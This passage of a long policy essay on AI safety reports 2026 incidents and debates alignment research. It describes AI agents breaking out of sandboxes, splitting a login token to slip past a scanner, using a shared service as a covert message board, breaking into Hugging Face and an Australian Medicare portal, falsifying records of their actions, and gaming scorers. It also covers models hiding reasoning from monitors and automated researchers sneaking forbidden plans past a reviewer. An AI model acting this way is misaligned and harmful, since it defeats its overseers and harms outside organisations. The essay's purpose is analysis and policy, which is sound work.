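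For the expected loss to fall, the lessons from each release also have to reduce the chance of failure faster than the possible damage grows. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $10 million, an expected loss of $2 million. With each new model, the developer's lessons halve the chance of failure, but the possible damage triples. After four more models, the chance has fallen to 1.25%, but a failure would cost $810 million, so the expected loss has risen to about $10 million. If the possible damage grew by only 50% with each model, the expected loss would instead fall to about $0.6 million.

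### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

A 2026 case seems to meet the first four conditions. OpenAI had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and allowed limited internal use while monitoring the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

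In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the test's public rules called for posting them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

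OpenAI withdrew access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can seem harmless alone. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged all the missed cases to be low-severity. In one of these, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing resources for no good reason.

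OpenAI then restored limited access and said on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Even if the model had completed 300 sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1% per session.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security team found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install programs through a shared service called Artifactory.

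The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several points at which the company could have learned more.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
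|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team saw forbidden internet access and message-board activity around this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test |
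| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Staff rebuilt it, removed a shared password, blocked the known flaws and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and rebuilt the message board | No alert led to an investigation until 19 July |

Between 10 and 13 July, agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done.

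The break-in was limited, and OpenAI says it did not affect customer data. But the company can take little credit for that, because activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the same access could have done far more harm if they had been pursuing a different goal.

OpenAI and the outside investigators largely agree about the cause but emphasize different parts of it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and their training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and for communicating in ways they shouldn't. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that looking for solutions online was a main driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues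 think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. The difference affects what needs fixing, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that want to fool the scorer.

The outside investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned repairs, and there was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also test an explanation directly by removing parts of that data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

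OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It also required automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). After one of the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

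OpenAI already had some of the protection. In a later test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had left many safeguards off to measure how dangerous the models could be. It had used monitoring to restore the long-running model safely, but had not extended monitoring to the ExploitGym tests.

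### The pauses and the shelved release

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

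Less than a month later, an agent escaped again during a training run. It exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system (DNS), which matches website names to addresses, and reached the live internet. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this happened on 20 September and that the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded much faster this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a staff member began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

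By late October, OpenAI was describing how it would resume. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI was producing these failures on purpose, in a place where it expected them and could watch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

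The same post confirms that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned to release it in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Mowshowitz's condition for iterative deployment was that companies use it partly to decide when to stop, and OpenAI did so here at some commercial cost. But the fault resembled one OpenAI had been trying to remove since July, when agents continued an attack that some of them had recognised as outside their task.

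### Whether the lessons carried over

Supporters of the continuum view can point out that all these failures were survivable and led to changes. The clearest improvement is in how quickly OpenAI notices problems. In July, agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led to an investigation, compared with 15 minutes in September. Staff also found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use the model.

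Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view can answer that OpenAI became better at detecting escapes but still could not prevent them. The long-running model got out of its sandbox, and so did agents in May, July and September. The early July repairs closed particular holes, but the agents found another within two days. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some failures may also have stayed hidden. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

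Counting incidents can't settle which side is right, because a company with better monitoring finds failures it would once have missed. The count can therefore rise while models become safer. More capable models also have more ways to fail. A better measure would be whether new models try to escape less often in the same tests, including ones they haven't trained on, and whether people outside OpenAI can check the results.

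The evidence shows that OpenAI could detect and correct misbehaviour in 2026, and that its staff often had the information they needed before the worst happened. The company was slowed down because warnings didn't reach the right people and safeguards didn't cover every test. Companies can fix these ordinary organisational faults by giving staff clear authority to stop a test and by investigating small incidents properly, but faults of this kind return under commercial pressure.

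None of this shows what would happen with an AI that people could no longer stop, which is the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Before and After. In September, somebody had time to read an alert and act during the agent's escape. A much more capable system might need only those 18 minutes, or might avoid setting off the alert. In July, agents were already working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

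All four cases also happened before any public release. Iterative deployment usually means controlling who may use a finished model, but the break-in at Hugging Face resulted from a test meant to inform those decisions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach was a reckless experiment on the public. The break-in partly supports his complaint, because OpenAI learned from a test that harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

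### Asking for assurance before training

In September, OpenAI moved some way towards anticipating failures with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where accidents can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them.

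OpenAI's first guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that try to hack their tests, and measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and have a system that can automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release.

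A safety case would have made some of the July mistakes harder to make. Before restarting ExploitGym on 7 July, staff would have had to explain in writing why agents could not reach the internet through Artifactory, and the events of May and June would have been obvious evidence against that claim. But staff might have replied that they had just rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws. The agents then used a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so a reasonable-looking safety case could still have been wrong.

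Safety cases don't replace learning from failures, since much of their evidence would come from earlier incidents and tests. But they put the burden of proof on the company, which has to stop a run if it can't argue convincingly that the run is safe. Under the approach Brundage feared, a run continues until somebody shows that it is dangerous. In 2025, MIRI's writer had already asked for the burden of proof to fall on companies, though for superintelligence he wanted a far higher standard of proof than OpenAI is proposing.

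OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, but doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its critics raise a similar objection to the continuous-world argument, that what a company learns from one system may not hold for the next.

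## Empirical research on today's models versus research meant to work the first time

Alignment researchers also disagree about how far lessons from one AI system apply to the next. Those who work on prosaic alignment improve their methods by trial and error on current kinds of models, while those who aim for methods that work the first time want good reasons to trust a system before anyone runs it.

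### What each kind of researcher does

The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic" in 2016 for powerful AI that companies might build by scaling up known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that if this was possible, researchers could start working on alignment immediately, using the machine learning systems they already had.

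Most prosaic work is a loop in which researchers train a model, test it, find a failure, change the training and test again. For example, they might measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, a fault called sycophancy. They would then train it on examples of politely standing by correct answers and check that it hadn't become worse at maths.

This work now has several specialities. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. Others work on scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

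In the newest speciality, AI runs the research loop. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that corrects faults such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an experiment in which Claude looked for better ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic runs and funds a continuing programme of this kind, and its other recent projects include a search for types of question that reliably make a model behave badly.

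Research meant to work the first time starts from theory. Much of MIRI's technical work was on the mathematics of agents, which are systems that pursue goals. Its researchers asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and what kind of goals would let it accept being switched off. They hoped for answers that would hold however capable the agent became.

Other first-attempt researchers try to prove that a system will stay within safe limits. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, one of which is being shut down. It considers agents that reliably shut down in one environment and proves that, for two types of agent, a small enough change to the environment doesn't make the agent much less safe. For one of the two types, it also gives an upper limit on how quickly safety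 can decline as the change gets larger. To apply such a theorem to superhuman AI, somebody would have to show that the move from a laboratory test to real power counts as a small change. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Before and After implies that this move isn't small.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for proof-based work in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI run something like a power grid only if a proof showed that the risk would stay below an agreed limit. The proof would rely on a mathematical model of the grid, so an error in that model could make a valid proof useless.

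Theory also takes time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by a Google DeepMind team, says approaches with theoretical guarantees might be more robust but may not be ready in time. The team thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it prefers methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process.

Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that researchers who understood a model well enough to align it would also see how to make it more capable, and probably sooner. This applies to interpretability as well as theory. This is one reason he wants to stop AI development altogether instead of pausing it to give alignment researchers more time.

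### Whether methods keep working on stronger models

Prosaic research can prevent a takeover only if methods that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" that if people can see AI's problems and fix them one by one, humanity will probably survive anyway. He concluded that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on cases where this process breaks down, because extinction is most likely there.

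The process could break down because AI becomes too powerful too quickly, or because a deceptive AI hides its faults. Ordinary training could also cause this, because when developers reward answers that look good to human judges, they reward a model both for solving problems and for hiding them.

Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their safety methods as they go and prepare for the next few steps in capability, without needing a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI.

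The assumption doesn't limit how fast AI improves from month to month. If AI systems did most AI research, several years' worth of progress might take a few weeks. The DeepMind team would still call this continuous, because research effort would have risen too. It expects AI to do much of the safety work then, since people would have very little time to notice and fix new problems.

Some surprises are compatible with the assumption. Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden improvement if it meets three conditions:

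- It is not too large, so a model doesn't go from failing a task completely to doing it reliably in one step.
- Such improvements are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable cost.
- It affects a narrow ability, leaving the model's other weaknesses to limit what it can do.

Shah and colleagues cite fairly good evidence that average performance over many tasks can be predicted. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. In another, forecasts of broad test scores for models trained with ten times as much computing power were wrong by up to 20 points. Individual tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where accuracy jumped from chance to more than 90%. The two they describe both involved a roughly tenfold increase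 in training computing power.

A smooth rise in ability could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned AI would try to take over only if it had at least an even chance of success, and four successive models have chances of 20%, 35%, 45% and 52%. Each step is small, but only the fourth model would try to take over. The smooth rise would help developers predict roughly when a model might become able to take over, but testing the first three models' behaviour wouldn't show what the fourth would do.

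In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, expect more warning than that. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not others, so people can observe problems and correct them. They also point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

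Barnett and colleagues also reject MIRI's comparison with evolution. Natural selection could influence human desires only through genes, which contain far less information than a brain. Training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly, so they expect it to produce the intended motives much more reliably. This objection is reasonable, but training still selects for behaviour in the situations that developers test, and a model could behave well in those situations because of motives other than the intended ones.

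Results can also fail to carry over when the model stays the same. In another of Anthropic's projects, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a company that tested only single agents would have missed the drop in alignment.

### Asking trusted AI to align its successor

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that people may never have to align a vastly superhuman AI themselves. Developers would build AI of roughly human ability, make it trustworthy, and then ask it to align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next one. If developers could run 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher at ten times human speed, the copies would do 100,000 years of research in one year, although some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

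In one version of the plan, the first AI only has to be trustworthy enough to follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers would ask it to build an AI they could trust with 24-month projects. The first AI could supervise work harder than its own by having many copies of itself check one result. It could also test its successor on questions whose answers it had looked up, such as forecasts of events that had already happened, while keeping those answers hidden.

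Barak noted that Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such AI to be either too weak to solve the problem or too dangerous to trust. The reply's author thinks thousands of year-long projects might be enough, even if no single AI is a genius. Several readers objected that the plan assumes the first AI is trustworthy, when making it so is the hardest step. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where cheating is much easier to detect than in alignment research.

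### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a small part of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and revealing private information.

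For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't train the small model to copy Claude. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

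They measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. If new training raises a model's score from 40% to 85%, it has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75% of the gap. The table gives the main results, including some from Anthropic's summary.

| What was measured | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Best AI method for each of the ten faults | 26% to 96% |
| Deception: AI agents, average of several runs | 85% |
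| Deception: average of six human researchers | 20% |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 after training designed by a weaker Claude | 65% |
| Released version of Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% |

The methods also reduced all ten faults on a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve, and they kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The treated models did better than untreated ones on nearly all the faults in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to tempt a model into bad behaviour. This is direct evidence that a safety method can carry over to a larger model, although even these larger models were far weaker than the most capable models of 2026.

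The comparison with people makes the AI look better than it is. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing the results. The agents made around 150 attempts at each fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores will usually be partly luck. On deception, the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the tests, using AI to find promising methods cheaply, and then having people improve those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

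The last two rows of the table are the closest to the plan for aligning a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and came close to the result of Anthropic's full alignment training. But the two models are only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the trained model's score on Petri, the tool that produced the final result, so the 65% may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use.

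Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 usually reveals in its written reasoning when it intends to cheat, but warns that future models may not.

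### When Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

A few weeks later, OpenAI reported that one of its models had already become harder to monitor in this way. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check these steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers had signed a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported.

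In March 2026, the method still looked fairly secure. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better at controlling its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths of output.

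OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could evade monitors while deliberately doing badly on a test, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it would do so on its own. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

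Astra was better aligned than Sol on OpenAI's other tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. A model can misbehave less often and also be better at hiding it, but better hiding makes the lower number of warnings harder to trust if OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to find misbehaviour.

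Prosaic researchers can say that their process worked, since OpenAI measured the decline and announced it at the release. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools. First-attempt researchers can answer that evidence from 13 models in March did not hold for a new model six months later. Either way, Astra was weak enough for people to discover the problem, so the episode doesn't show whether they would discover it in a superhuman AI.

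The next change, Astra's "looped" design, may be larger. It passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before the model writes anything, so more of the reasoning can happen without words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A standard would let prosaic researchers keep reading models' reasoning, as they do now, but companies might have to give up some performance to follow it.

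### The charge that prosaic research gives false confidence

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Somebody has to combine all the evidence into one judgement about whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers can't test whether that judgement is right, because they would have to give the model a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

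Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes to be hard to find. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. AI also makes mistakes a human reviewer might not look for. For example, an agent could save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

They are especially concerned that many pieces of evidence could share a hidden flaw. In an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and researchers give it ten tests. An honest model passes all of them, while a scheming model has a one in three chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any model pass, the chance that it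 is scheming falls only to about 1 in 81, and a thousand more tests with the same flaw would hardly lower it.

In other sciences, later experiments usually expose mistakes like this. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and nobody died because of the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such corrections, because their mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous AI.

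Anthropic's pre-release checks have already given it false reassurance. In 2026 it studied security incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and concluded that these checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can't complete without going outside the permitted targets. The study also found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, perhaps because of better training. Anthropic's methods therefore seem to have improved its models while leaving it too confident about how safe they were.

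The charge is strongest when a company uses good test scores as evidence about a much more capable system. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a method reduced a known fault in a known model. Chen and colleagues mainly make that narrower claim, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. Research meant to work the first time can also mislead people. For example, ten proofs that all assume the same wrong description of how an AI works give no more protection than one.

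### The charge that first-attempt research cannot be tested

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions that anyone could check on current models, because bad behavior supports the theory and a model that behaves well may be pretending. They compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The suspicion could be true, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

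One reader replied that an argument can be sound before anyone has observed what it predicts, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. This is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but a funder can't use it to judge which theoretical research is making progress.

Parts of first-attempt research can be tested. Other mathematicians can check a proof, and a theory of how AI systems work should predict strange failures in current models before anyone finds them. Soares proposes a similar standard, in which researchers would show they understood a model by writing small programs by hand that do part of what it does and by identifying its odd weaknesses in advance. Several teams that could do this would then compare their predictions about more capable models. He doesn't think the field is close to meeting this standard.

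Neither theories nor prosaic methods can be tested fully on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Another reader of Soares's essay defended experiments by pointing to the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published theory of flight was wrong and collected their own data. In the reader's account, they solved steering only after they had built a glider capable enough to practise on. The comparison supports learning from working systems, but a glider crash endangered only whoever was aboard.

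### How each view would divide the research

On the continuum view, most of the money should go to prosaic research, because it improves the models people use now and produces results soon enough to prevent the next accident. Wentworth's argument has less force here, because he was concerned with extinction. Trial and error could work well enough for humanity to survive and still allow a series of disasters that each kill thousands of people. Better prosaic methods would reduce the number of disasters needed to learn each lesson. Some proof-based research would also be worth funding, especially for AI that controls power grids or other systems where one failure does great damage.

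On the all-or-nothing view, first-attempt research can deserve a large share even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose there is a 70% chance that trial and error works for superhuman AI, and that the risk of total failure is 2% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The first case contributes 1.4 percentage points to the overall risk and the second contributes 15. If empirical research on today's models halves the risk in the first case and does nothing in the second, it removes 0.7 points. First-attempt research would do as much good by cutting the risk in the second case from 50% to about 47.7%.

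The comparison changes if prosaic research also helps in the second situation, perhaps by producing AI that speeds up work on theory. If prosaic research also cut the risk in that situation by 5%, first-attempt research would have to cut that risk by almost 10% to match it.

The choice also depends on how much time is available. A theory that takes 30 years to develop is of little use if superhuman AI arrives in five. A funder who expects that and sees no prospect of a halt might put most of the research money into automated prosaic work, because only that could finish in time. There is much more reason to fund theory for someone who thinks governments could enforce a long halt. This is one way MIRI's political aims affect the value of technical research.

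A funder unsure which view is right could pay for tests of whether safety methods still work on more capable models. Researchers would predict how well a method will work on the next, more capable model, and independent testers would check the prediction when that model exists. If the predictions kept failing, the funder would have a reason to move money towards theory or towards halting AI development. Repeated success would support empirical research on today's models, though only as a guide to models not much more capable than those tested.

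Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that doesn't require waiting for a new model. Researchers would choose tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and ask non-experts to supervise an AI's work on them. The experts would then check whether a method such as debate had helped the non-experts find the AI's mistakes.

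## Government preparedness and incident response for mid-scale AI disasters

Better research may prevent some AI disasters, but governments also need to prepare for the ones that happen anyway. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may be inevitable. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied complex technologies whose parts depend closely on one another. In these systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before operators understand them. Jackson expects more of these "normal accidents" as companies add fast-acting AI agents to already complicated systems. Each incident he considers would cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out the benefits of AI.

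A full response has six stages: detecting the incident, reporting it, deciding who leads, containing the damage, restoring services and investigating the cause. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union already do this for floods, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks. Much of the work is therefore adapting their existing systems.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites this breach and the one at Hugging Face as examples of events that governments may need to warn each other about.

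The breach shows where delays can occur, although it was not a mid-scale disaster. The ranges below allow for any day in June and August.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's awareness | 1 to 3 months |
| From OpenAI's awareness to the government's | 10 to 40 days |
| From the government's awareness to the hearing | 26 days |

If an agent had instead been altering patients' medication records, the same timetable would have left doctors relying on false information for at least ten weeks before the government heard about it.

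### Detecting an incident

AI companies are usually best placed to notice misbehaviour by their own agents because they can read the agents' records. The operator of a health portal may see only unusual traffic and be unable to tell whose agent is causing it. Businesses that use agents may also miss misbehaviour. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

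Governments can detect some effects of a mid-scale AI disaster. The cybersecurity agency CISA in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain and national response teams in the EU collect reports of cyberattacks, and health agencies track outbreaks. These agencies would notice if dozens of hospitals lost the use of their computers in a day, but might take much longer to connect the failures to one AI model. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test models, usually before release, but those tests can't show what thousands of running copies are doing months later.

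*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for research on ways to identify AI agents so that investigators can trace their actions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth main research area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

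The EU has had trouble finding enough people to watch for new dangers from AI. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety code for AI developers said that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments. In the same statement, which accompanies the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a team to do this and for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit.

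American researchers had raised similar concerns earlier. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI that escaped human control, a foreign power that stole a model, and users who bypassed a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They identified gaps and recommended better monitoring and response plans. At the time, an executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

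### What companies have to report

California now has the main American law on reporting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of three things:

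- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This sets the threshold for "catastrophic" near the bottom of the mid-scale range. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, 51 casualties would count only as "substantial" harm and a $1 billion loss as "severe". The law's requirement about the model's behaviour excludes many larger losses. For example, the law probably wouldn't cover a theft of several billion dollars by criminals who directed an AI tool themselves.

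Developers don't have to report every event that involves a catastrophic risk. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
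- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the deception rule covers events that have not yet hurt anyone or done great damage. The law's protections for employees who report dangers use a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage.

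New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it in early 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same harm thresholds and four kinds of incident as California's law, but its main deadline is much shorter.

The EU requires reports of much smaller harms. Under its AI Act, a single death can make an incident serious, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains. So can serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. European Union's *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report these incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives exact deadlines for the first report:

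- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
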